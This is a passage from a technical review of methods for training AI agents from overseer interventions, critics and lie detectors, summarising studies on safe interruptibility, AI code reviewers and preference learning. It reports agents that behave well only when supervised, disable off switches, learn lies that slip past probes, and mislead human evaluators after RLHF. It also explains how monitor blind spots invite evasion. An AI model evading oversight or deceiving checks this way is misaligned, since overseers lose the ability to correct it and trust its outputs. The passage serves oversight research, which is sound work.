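| None | 66% | 99% |
| Overseer misses 80% of the steps it should stop | 31% | 99% |
| Overseer misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| False alarm in 80% of runs | 47% | 92% |
| False alarm in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied widely between repetitions, so small changes in them mean little. RIFT tolerated misses better than false alarms, because a random miss only reduces the average penalty, while a false alarm ends the run and prevents the agent from learning about anything later in it.

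This is encouraging, because Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the KL penalty has to be weak enough. If the overseer in the invented task objects to 13.6% of rushes, the agent still rushes about one time in ten with ω at 0.1, and the average value is −2.2. With ω at 0.01, it almost never rushes. The simulated misses were also random, so every kind of bad action still drew some objections. But if nobody recognises a mirror push as a deletion, its φ is zero, and no choice of ω will remove it.

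Pronovost and colleagues ran no experiments with human overseers. They argue that simulation suits their purpose because it lets them control exactly when interventions happen. The simulations support their account of why avoidance fails, but can't show how informative people's objections are.

### When the objection comes late

An overseer often reacts some time after the mistake. In another test on the lander, Pronovost and colleagues delayed each stop by a fixed number of steps:

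| Delay in steps | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RIFT probably held up because the prior still favoured landing even when the penalty fell on the wrong steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning spreads a late penalty back to earlier actions, much as a safety critic does with harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action 32 steps before the penalised one receives about 0.72 of the penalty. Harmless steps are penalised too, until the agent has seen them in runs without an objection. For example, a coding agent lists branches before both good and bad clean-ups, so it needs experience of both to learn that listing is harmless.

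*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) spreads the blame for a takeover over several steps when labelling the data. It marks a chosen fraction of the agent's steps just before the takeover as bad and the earlier ones as good enough. If the agent took ten steps and the fraction is 0.3, the first seven count as good enough and the last three as bad. The developer can also mark the start of the human's own driving as bad, because the person takes over in a bad position even if they then act well.

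The method trains a cost estimate, in which a higher number means a worse action, to satisfy three kinds of constraint:

- For a good-enough step, the cost should be at or below a threshold.
- For a bad step, it should be above the threshold.
- While the human is in control, the human's action should cost less than any alternative.

The agent then picks the action with the lowest estimated cost. Spencer and colleagues explain that a method using only the third constraint learns to recover from trouble but not to avoid it. For example, a car trained that way learns to steer back from the edge of the track, while the first two constraints also teach it that the middle is better. In their driving tests, the car learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control, or a few hundred samples.

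The labels are correct only if the overseer takes over as soon as the agent leaves the good-enough region. If the overseer is inattentive, the early part of the run contains bad steps labelled as good enough.

### Objecting to what the agent is about to do

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) applies a human's objection to predicted future states. Before the agent acts, a model predicts where the agent will be over the next ten steps, about one second of driving, if it keeps repeating its current action. The human sees this path as a line of dots on the screen and takes over if it leads to a crash. The agent therefore receives the objection before it reaches the dangerous states.

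An agent corrected early gets little practice in the states where it most needs the correction, so Cai and colleagues copy each correction onto the first few predicted states. If the human steers left where the agent would have gone straight, they record left as better than straight at the current position and at each of the next four predicted positions. One part of the training makes the human's action more probable relative to the agent's in all these states, and another trains the agent to imitate what the human actually did.

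If the number of predicted states, called the preference horizon, is too short, the data miss many of the risky states, and if it is too long, the correction may no longer be right for the later ones. For example, a driver who steers left now may need to straighten up a moment later. Cai and colleagues derive a bound on the agent's shortfall that includes both sources of error. A horizon of four steps worked best in the driving simulator.

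With real people supervising the simulated car, the agent completed 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of which were controlled by humans. The experiment took 12 minutes. The best earlier method reached 46% with 4,900 human steps, and a human driver completed 95%. The method of Spencer and colleagues reached only 1%, but a competitor ran this test, in heavy traffic and with little training.

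Cai and colleagues then used a trained policy in place of the human to find out which parts of the data mattered:

| What the agent learned from | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
| Imitating the human's actual driving only | 42% |
| Preferences at predicted states only | 4% |
| Full method, with the agent's rejected actions replaced by random ones | 38% |
| Full method, with the human's actions replaced by random ones | 45% |

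The agent needed to know both what the human had rejected and what they had done instead. When an overseer only refuses a command, the agent learns just the first, which is a reason to record a replacement whenever the overseer offers one. Cai and colleagues assume that the replacement is correct, but acknowledge that people's corrections can be poor or inconsistent. They tested the method only in simulation. The method worked with fairly rough predictions. A simple physics formula that treated all other traffic as stationary gave 78%, almost as good as running the simulator ahead.

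Spreading credit from an intervention can also backfire. Teegavarapu and colleagues reward the agent for taking the actions a human chose during a takeover. If this bonus spreads back to earlier steps, as rewards usually do, the steps that led to the takeover look valuable too, and the agent learns to get into situations that prompt one. They prevent this by training two estimates of future reward. The first includes only the task reward. The second adds the bonus and guides the agent's choices, but uses the first to estimate the value of later steps. Without this separation, success rates fell as the bonus grew.

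### What an agent learns from being overridden

During training, a shield or a person may replace the agent's action, and this can change what the agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from fetching boxes.

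Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value *Q* of each action by adding the reward *r* to the discounted value of what comes next:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)
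- Sarsa: *r* + γ × (value of the action actually taken in the next state)

Q-learning gives going outside its full value because it uses the best action available to the robot in the rain, which is still to carry a box. Sarsa gives going outside a lower value because it uses the action actually taken, which is the shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't, although a simple change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible too.

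*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any rule for replacing actions. It also includes a small test in which an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. Honest work earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one more point in either. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the agent cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a 3-point penalty.

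| Algorithm | Where it works | In the simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, modified Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat and is stopped | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Would cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Cheats | 3 |

The modified Sarsa uses the next action the policy would have chosen, even if the supervisor replaced it. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. Ordinary Sarsa learned to go where there was no supervision, and evolution strategies learned to behave well only while the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and the modified Sarsa arguably preferable despite getting the least reward, because the supervisor keeps catching them and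 so learns that the reward is flawed.

Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In another test, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise sometimes stop it. In a third, it could drink whisky that made its later actions partly random. Agents trained with Q-learning left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with ordinary Sarsa or evolution strategies did the opposite. These algorithms don't distinguish between the two cases, because in both, something replaces the agent's later actions.

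### Choosing an algorithm

An algorithm that leaves overrides out of its estimates is safer if a developer doesn't want the agent to learn to get around the overseer. Such an agent may keep proposing actions that the shield blocks, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Methods that reinforce whatever led to a high total score are riskier. The algorithms that developers commonly use for language models are probably riskier too, because they raise the probability of choices made in high-scoring runs, though Langlois and Everitt didn't test them.

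How the developer records training data matters as much as the algorithm. Suppose a shield replaces a deletion with a harmless listing of branches. If the developer records the listing as the agent's action, Q-learning learns only about listing. If the developer records the deletion as the action and the listing as its result, the shield becomes part of the agent's environment, and even Q-learning will take it into account. Langlois and Everitt point out that a developer can get the right behaviour in both the whisky and the off-switch tests by recording the whisky's interference as part of the environment and the off switch's as an override.

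The proofs also require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, but a shield that always blocks deletions prevents this. Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by letting some interruptions fail during training and making them more reliable over time. That is acceptable when a failed interruption leaves a robot in the rain, but not when it lets an agent delete the only copy of a colleague's work.

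Penalising the agent for objections largely cancels the benefit of ignoring overrides, because objections then affect the reward again. If the warehouse robot lost a point each time someone carried it in from the rain, going outside would be worth 0 on average, and even a robot trained with Q-learning would stay indoors. The developer should therefore penalise only objections to something the agent did wrong, which the recorded reason can also help identify.

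If the penalty depends on a person actually objecting, the agent can also reduce it by acting when nobody is watching. A predictor can remove that incentive if it scores every proposed action, whether or not anyone is there to object. But a predictor trained on clicks on permission prompts can bring the incentive back, because it may learn that people object less often late in a session. If its inputs include the number of earlier prompts, the agent receives a smaller penalty for the same deletion at the sixtieth prompt than at the first. The developer can prevent this by setting that input to the same value for every action when calculating the penalty.

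## Critics that state the objection in words

A critic's written objection shows the agent what to change, unlike a penalty or a bare refusal, and a person can check it. If the critic writes that three of the old branches have no other copy, a user can check the server within a minute, whereas a predicted objection of 0.9 gives them nothing to look up. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, base their case for critics on this difference, since confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. They concede that checking is not always easier. The objection "Your colleagues will be annoyed" is about as hard to verify as the original question of whether to delete the branches is to answer.

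The basic procedure has three steps:

1. The agent writes a draft, which may be an answer, a plan or a command.
2. The critic writes down what is wrong with it.
3. The agent revises the draft with the criticism in front of it.

Coding products that explain their denials already do something similar. The feedback improves the current plan but does not change the agent itself, so a lasting change requires training. Developers can train the agent to produce the revised plan directly from the original request, or to prefer the revision to its own draft. They can also convert the critic's judgement into a score and use that as a reward.

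### Noticing a flaw and stating it

Saunders, who had led the 2017 video-game experiments, worked with Yeh and other colleagues at OpenAI to train a language model both to answer questions about short texts and to criticise answers. The model learned from examples by people, who wrote questions, such as a request to summarise a story's setting, and criticised the model's answers.

To test whether the criticisms were useful, the researchers had people list every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight of the model's criticisms. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted. People found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers judged about the same share of the listed flaws to be valid in both conditions (71% and 73%), so the help didn't simply make people accept bad criticisms.

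The model did not always state the flaws it seemed to detect. The researchers compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers. In one, the model estimated whether each answer contained a flaw, without saying what it was. In the other, the model wrote a criticism of each answer and a human judged how serious it was. For summaries, the model's estimates led to better choices, and the gap didn't narrow in larger models. Written criticisms did better for addition and for a reading test. Part of the gap for summaries might exist because the model recognises the style of a writer whose summaries usually have flaws, and so judges the summary correctly without having found a specific flaw in it.

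A developer therefore has a reason to keep the numerical predictor alongside the critic. If the predictor assigns a 0.9 probability to an objection to a mirror push and the critic finds nothing wrong, the lack of a written objection is weak evidence that the push is safe.

The larger models could also use criticisms to improve their own summaries, but this beat rewriting without criticisms only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. Even then, writing several rewrites without criticisms and choosing the best appeared to work at least as well.

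### Criticism from written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) bases its objections on a list of 16 principles. Researchers at Anthropic gave a helpful model about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They asked the model to identify what was harmful about each answer and then rewrite it. They did this four times for each answer, using a principle chosen at random each time, and trained a new model on the rewritten answers together with ordinary helpful ones.

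The next stage was reinforcement learning. A model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, such as preferring the answer a wise and polite person would more likely give. Another model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness but none for harm. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. It also rarely dodged sensitive questions, whereas the earlier assistant often did.

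Bai and colleagues had the model rewrite its answers both with and without first criticising them in writing. The criticism step helped small models but made no noticeable difference in large ones. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. The researchers kept the step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That seems doubtful when the criticism is wrong, because it gives a false account of why the answer changed.

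### CriticGPT and invented bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to criticise code. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug and described it as if they had caught it in a review. They also ranked several criticisms of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write criticisms that the reward model scored highly. The planted bug gave the contractors something definite to look for. They agreed less when ranking criticisms of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse.

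Contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor who saw the criticism found a substantial fault in 24% of the answers. When a second contractor checked flawless-rated answers without a criticism, the figure was only 6%. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

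The critic's main weakness was inventing bugs. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include trivial or imaginary ones. In other words, *recall*, the share of real problems that the critic finds, rises while *precision*, the share of its complaints that are right, falls. McAleese and colleagues made the balance adjustable by generating 28 candidate criticisms and choosing the one with the highest value of

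reward-model score + *k* × number of passages criticised

A larger *k* favours longer criticisms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's output caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. The researchers didn't know which balance between real and invented bugs would produce the best coding model, because finding out would take a separate round of training for each setting. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, and acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent errors.

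### Why deployed reviewers favour precision

By the end of 2025 an automated reviewer was checking every pull request at OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say they gave up some recall to get more precision because developers bypass a noisy tool. They estimate the value of a comment as

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

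Suppose a comment has a 0.6 chance of being right and would save an hour if it is. Checking it takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. On average, the comment saves 36 − 5 − 4 = 27 minutes. With the same checking and false-alarm times, a comment about a typo that has a 0.95 chance of being right and would save two minutes is worth 1.9 − 5 − 0.5 = −3.6 minutes, so the critic should leave it out even though it is almost certainly correct.

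Giving the reviewer the whole codebase and letting it run code improved both precision and recall. The changed lines alone don't show what else depends on them. A predictor has the same problem when it receives only a Git command, which doesn't show what is on the server.

Trębacz and colleagues use a different critic for training. Many false alarms are acceptable in an automatic check that scores a coding model, because no person has to read them. The check can also use extra information about the task instead of inferring what a developer wanted. They warn that one critic for both jobs could fail at both, partly because a model that learns to score well with it may become overcautious.

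Anthropic's code review system also filters out false alarms. Several agents look for bugs in parallel and check each other's findings, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. The share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and a human still decides whether to approve each pull request. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes an automated system that approves some of the less risky changes itself and sends the riskier ones to people.

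Favouring precision can lead reviewers to leave out real bugs. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the most frequent problem with AI review was incomplete comments, which 54% of developers encountered at least half the time. Some of these comments may be correct but poorly explained, so the figure doesn't measure how many bugs the AI reviewers left out.

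### Training the critic on what happens next

A criticism can be correct and still fail to improve the draft. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) replaced a small critic with a larger one while keeping the draft and the revising model the same. A judging model rated the larger critic's comments more highly, but the revisions hardly improved. When they instead kept the criticism the same and used a larger model to revise, the revisions followed the criticism more closely and improved much more.

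They therefore trained a critic for one particular agent. A judging model reads the request, the draft, the criticism and the revision together. It gives the criticism a high score if it identifies a real weakness, the agent acts on it and that aspect of the draft improves. Scoring only the final draft would reward vague criticism whenever the agent improved without its help. A critic with 8 billion parameters trained this way gave better results than one with 120 billion that was not. They then alternated between training the critic and the agent, because criticism that suited the agent at the start may be useless once the agent has improved. The tasks were creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key, so the gains partly reflect the judging models' preferences.

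When there is a right answer, the reward can be simpler. *ProCrit* (2026) describes a critic for a model that detects sarcasm. The critic earns +1 if its feedback turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if the answer changes and ends up wrong, and 0 otherwise. *ReCrit* (2026) applies a similar idea to the model that receives the criticism. It scores abandoning a right answer under criticism separately from being wrong all along, while ordinary scoring treats the two the same. This training should make an agent less likely to give in to a bad objection. Developers can also prepare an agent to work without the critic. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has a model revise one draft using outside feedback and again using its own criticism, and rewards both revisions.

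*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), from the software company Imbue, describes a case where valid criticism led a model to damage working code. One agent fixed a bug, a second reviewed the fix and a third responded to the review. The reviewer correctly pointed out that a working fix had no tests. A weaker model added the tests but also rewrote correct arithmetic, broke an existing test and dismissed the failure as unrelated. Longer reviews made such damage more likely. The weaker model changed 46 lines on average after a full review and 19 after a summary, while a stronger model changed 11 and 9. Letting the weaker model skip anything it wasn't confident about prevented the worst failures. The experiment was small, and in its controlled part only one of 15 correct fixes got worse.

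### When a correct critic should stay silent

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, work out when interrupting an agent does more good than harm. They run the same tasks with and without a critic and measure three quantities:

- *p* is the share of tasks the agent fails on its own.
- *r* is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic.
- *d* is the share of the agent's successes that become failures with the critic.

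The critic rescues a fraction *pr* of all tasks and spoils a fraction (1 − *p*)*d*. It helps overall if *pr* > (1 − *p*)*d*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, so the condition is

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

If *r* is 0.15 and *d* is 0.10, the critic increases successes only when *p* exceeds 0.4. If the agent fails 60% of its tasks, the critic adds five successes per hundred tasks (0.6 × 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.05). If the agent fails 30%, the critic reduces successes by 2.5 per hundred, even if every failure it predicts is real.

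The condition also applies to a single interruption if *p* is the chance that this run will fail and *r* and *d* describe similar runs. It has the same form as the earlier threshold for blocking an action, with *d* replacing the harm from a false block and *r* replacing the harm from a miss. However, it counts all successes equally. If rescuing a run saves a colleague's work and matters ten times as much as spoiling one, the threshold becomes *d* / (10*r* + *d*), or about 0.06 with the same numbers. A critic may therefore be right to interrupt a deletion even when the chance of failure is too low to justify interrupting a clumsy plan.

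Vasudev and colleagues tested this with a small critic that predicted failure very well. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. With and without adjusted probabilities, this made four versions. The table shows the best of the four for each agent:

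| Tasks | Agent | Success alone | Success with critic | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several facts | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
| General assistant tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | −4.4 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | −3.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
| Simulated household tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
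| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

The critic helped only where agents nearly always failed, and the gains were small. The harm came from interruptions in the first step or two, when the agent already had the right answer. In one example, an agent correctly named a Cantonese slang term at once, but after three warnings it gave the answer in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling the question called for. MiniMax often got stuck in such loops, and the share of questions it never answered rose from 3% to 46%.

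Better prediction would not have helped much. On the questions, a perfect critic that interrupted only runs that were going to fail would have added 4 to 8 points. Letting the agent finish twice and choosing the better result, again with perfect judgement, would have added 7 to 11, though for the branch clean-up the agent could do this only on a disposable copy. Replacing a generic warning with an explanation suited to the task raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% without a critic, but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

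Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring *p*, *r* and *d* on about 50 tasks before switching a critic on. Their trial on household tasks gave *r* = 0.12 and *d* = 0.56, so the threshold was 0.82. Qwen failed 89% of the time, which is above the threshold, and the critic did help in the full test. But the estimate of *d* is rough because the trial had so few successes. The rates also have to come from the same kind of task. The researchers' pooled rates from the questions and the assistant tasks would put the threshold at about 0.56 for Qwen and 0.38 for GLM. Both agents failed far more of the assistant tasks than that, so the rule would have predicted that the critic would help on those tasks, but it did harm.

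### Errors that agents fix themselves

One reason to stay silent is that the agent may be about to correct itself. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without help. Half of these recoveries took at most two steps on desktop tasks, or three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78.

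On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. A critic that helped the older model might therefore interrupt the newer one too often. If the agent would have fixed an error and finished the task on its own, the run counts as a success without the critic, so interrupting it can only add to *d*.

Duan and colleagues also trained a model to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. The model identified 59% to 75% of the errors that agents failed to fix, depending on the agent. Roughly three in ten of its warnings were about errors that the agent did fix. They didn't interrupt any agents, so they can't show that acting on these predictions would have helped agents complete more tasks.

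A critic could wait before objecting to actions the agent can reverse, but object before the agent takes one it can't. Waiting two steps is sensible when an agent has typed a city into the wrong box, but after it has deleted the only copy of a branch, there may be nothing left to recover.

### Whose objections the critic states

A critic can reach the same verdict as the overseer for different reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two answers people had preferred and compared the models' reasons with the reasons people had written. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26% of its correct choices, and one smaller model did so for 44%. With only two options, a model can often guess right. If an overseer would object to an agent deleting remote branches, a critic that objects because the branch names are untidy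 has the right verdict but would mislead the agent about what to change.

To reward critics for giving the right reasons, Wang et al. have a language model extract the main points from the human's criticism and from the critic's, and measure the overlap with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose the overseer objects that colleagues still use two of the branches and that the agent should have asked. The critic mentions the colleagues, the untidy names and a missing log entry. One of the critic's three points matches (precision), and it has found one of the overseer's two (recall), so its F1 score is 0.4. If it had mentioned only the colleagues, the score would be 0.67. The critic earns a bonus for a score above 0.5 if its verdict is also right. Critics rewarded for recall alone gamed the measure, which they can do by adding complaints.

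On 49 hand-labelled examples, the version of this measure used in training agreed with the researchers' judgement 86% of the time, compared with 49% when the same language model was asked directly whether a criticism was sound. Critics trained with the bonus chose better and gave better reasons. In the study by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, however, people agreed only about 75% of the time on which criticism was more helpful, so matching one reviewer closely may mean learning that reviewer's habits.

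Companies more often count how many comments developers act on. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments. In open-source projects, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Developers' Feedback to CodeRabbit Reviews in the Wild*, found that of 31,073 developer responses to one AI reviewer, 36.4% accepted the reviewer's comment and 56.3% rejected it, often because it was wrong, redundant or at odds with what the developer intended. The three studies used different measures, so their results can't be used to rank the reviewers.

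These rates also leave out objections the critic never raised. Zhong and colleagues found that more than 95% of AI comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also shared knowledge about the project and asked why the author had made a choice. An overseer who knows that a colleague still needs a branch may object for a reason that isn't in the code.

Scoring a critic by how well it matches human comments gives it no credit for a real flaw that the human missed, although the overseer might well disapprove once they knew about it. Showing overseers the criticism and asking whether they agree can catch such flaws, but their answer is no longer independent of the critic. When Saunders, Yeh and colleagues showed people a model's criticisms, most of the flaws people reported came from the model, and people edited only 15% of the ones they used. A developer can get both kinds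 of evidence by having overseers write their own objections first, then showing them the critic's additional points along with the facts needed to check them.

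## When training changes conduct and when it teaches evasion

The training signal doesn't distinguish tracking from evasion, because two actions with equal task scores and equal predicted objections get the same reward, even if the overseer would approve of one and strongly object to the other. Whether the agent learns tracking or evasion therefore depends on other factors, such as how large the predictor's blind spots are and whether the agent finds them.

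### Training against a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this with language models that could tell the truth or lie. They assembled about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the background. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently.

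The set-up imitates a developer with two kinds of reviewer. Careful reviewers recognise lies but are expensive, while cheap reviewers prefer a lie to the truth unless someone warns them. The developer pays for careful labels on 5% of the examples and uses them to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects lies from a language model's internal activity. The probe then checks the remaining answers, and careful reviewers review those it flags. The experiment used a formula in place of the reviewers.

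An undetected lie earned 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These rewards determined how often the simulated reviewers preferred the lie in a pair:

P(lie preferred) = exp(*R*<sub>lie</sub>) / (exp(*R*<sub>lie</sub>) + exp(*R*<sub>truth</sub>))

The formula gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The paper prints 5% for the detected lie, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The labels therefore favoured lying when the detector missed it.

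If the detector caught lies at random, each with probability *p*, a lie would earn 2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p* on average. The truth earns 1, so it would earn more than a lie whenever *p* was above 1/3. Nearly all the detectors in the experiment caught more than a third of lies, so a model that couldn't influence *p* should have learned to tell the truth.

But the chance of detection varies from answer to answer. Suppose a detector catches 70% of lies overall: three quarters of them are caught 90% of the time, and the rest only 10% of the time. Lies earn −0.1 on average, but those in the larger group average −0.7 and those in the smaller group average 1.7, which is more than the truth earns. A model that tries many answers and gets a score for each will drift towards lies in the smaller group, and the detector will then catch less than 70% of its lies.

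The table shows three of the trained models. For each, telling the truth would have produced a higher reward than lying if the detector had caught lies at random.

| How the model learned | Lies the detector caught in the original data | Average reward for a lie caught at random | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scores on its own answers | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| From scores on its own answers | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
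| From a fixed set of answers | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

### Accuracy, exploration and the KL penalty

Among models that learned from their own answers, the share of lies jumped to more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of them. A small change in the detector's threshold can move its detection rate across that 70% level. When Cundy and Gleave let the detector flag 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1%, its detection rate rose from about 68% to about 91%. Developers of deployed reviewers often choose a lenient threshold to spare users false alarms, and that threshold could be too lenient for training.

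Exploration mattered as much as accuracy. The models that learned from their own answers were trained *on-policy* with GRPO, which has the model write several answers to each question and compares their scores. The *off-policy* alternative, DPO, learns only from the fixed pairs, and it kept lies under 25% at realistic detection rates. With a detector that catches 82% of lies, a model that simply copied the labels would lie about 23% of the time (0.82 × 12% + 0.18 × 73%). The DPO model's rate was not far from this, at 15%. It seems to have learned roughly how often lies win, but not which lies escape detection. The drawback of DPO is that on-policy training usually produces better models.

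The KL penalty also helped, because it held the model close to a reference model that seldom lied. Such a penalty can only preserve honesty that the reference model already has. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, the rate of undetected lies was roughly 90% under a weak penalty, and lying fell towards zero as the penalty grew. With the 91% detector, the penalty's strength mattered much less.

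In the GRPO runs, a reward model first learned to predict the reviewers' preferences, and the agent then trained on those predictions. When the detector catches nearly every lie, the reward model has few undetected lies to learn from, which may explain some of the agent's honesty at high detection rates. Cundy and Gleave also trained a reward model on the exact rewards. It recognised undetected lies better, and the agent trained with it generally lied more at a given detection rate. A more capable learner might therefore need a better detector to stay honest.

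But detectors also improve with model size. Given one lie and one truthful answer, a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model rated the lie more suspicious 98.1% of the time, and a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model did so 99.5% of the time. The researchers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend in lying. All the examples came from one dataset, and the experiment did not measure the quality of honest answers, so the 70% line is unlikely to apply unchanged to coding agents.

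### Random checks and final verdicts

In the main experiment, careful reviewers checked every flagged answer, so false alarms did not harm the model. In a variant, Cundy and Gleave skipped the review and gave −1 to every answer the detector flagged. With a detector that catches 80% of lies and flags 1% of truthful answers, this would save 48,600 careful reviews. The results were similar for middling detectors, and models were mostly honest at detection rates of 80% to 90%. Above 90%, where false alarms became common, lying increased again. These results are preliminary, but they matter here because a penalty based on predicted objections is also normally applied without checking the prediction.

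The developer could instead have careful reviewers check answers at random. The same reviewing effort would cover about 46% of the answers, by the formula Cundy and Gleave use for this comparison. Lying would then earn 2 − 3 × 0.455, or about 0.64, which is still less than telling the truth would earn. The model also couldn't make a check less likely by changing its answer.

The drawback is that reviewers have to check more than a third of all answers even if lies are rare. A heavier penalty reduces that share. If *U*, *T* and *D* are the rewards for an undetected lie, the truth and a detected lie, the truth pays better when

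*p* > (*U* − *T*) / (*U* − *D*)

Lowering *D* from −1 to −99 reduces the required share from 1/3 to 1/101, or about 1%. But with a penalty that large, a single mistaken accusation would greatly harm an honest model. These figures also hold only if reviewers recognise every lie they check.

### When the overseer has the same blind spots

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training a model on human approval can make people worse at recognising its errors. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The rewards imitated human judgement. For example, a program earned a point if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

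Afterwards, 35 people judged answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
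| Programs, reward based on the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The evaluators put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

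The models were small even for 2024, and people with more time might have caught more errors. But many objection predictors learn from people who have much less than three minutes. Training against such a predictor could reduce the predicted objections and the real ones without reducing the behavior the overseer would object to after a careful look.

The researchers also tried a kind of probe that almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on programs from their own model, which nobody had deliberately trained to mislead. A predictor trained on deliberately induced misconduct may therefore miss misconduct that training produces by accident.

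### Whether good conduct can earn the reward

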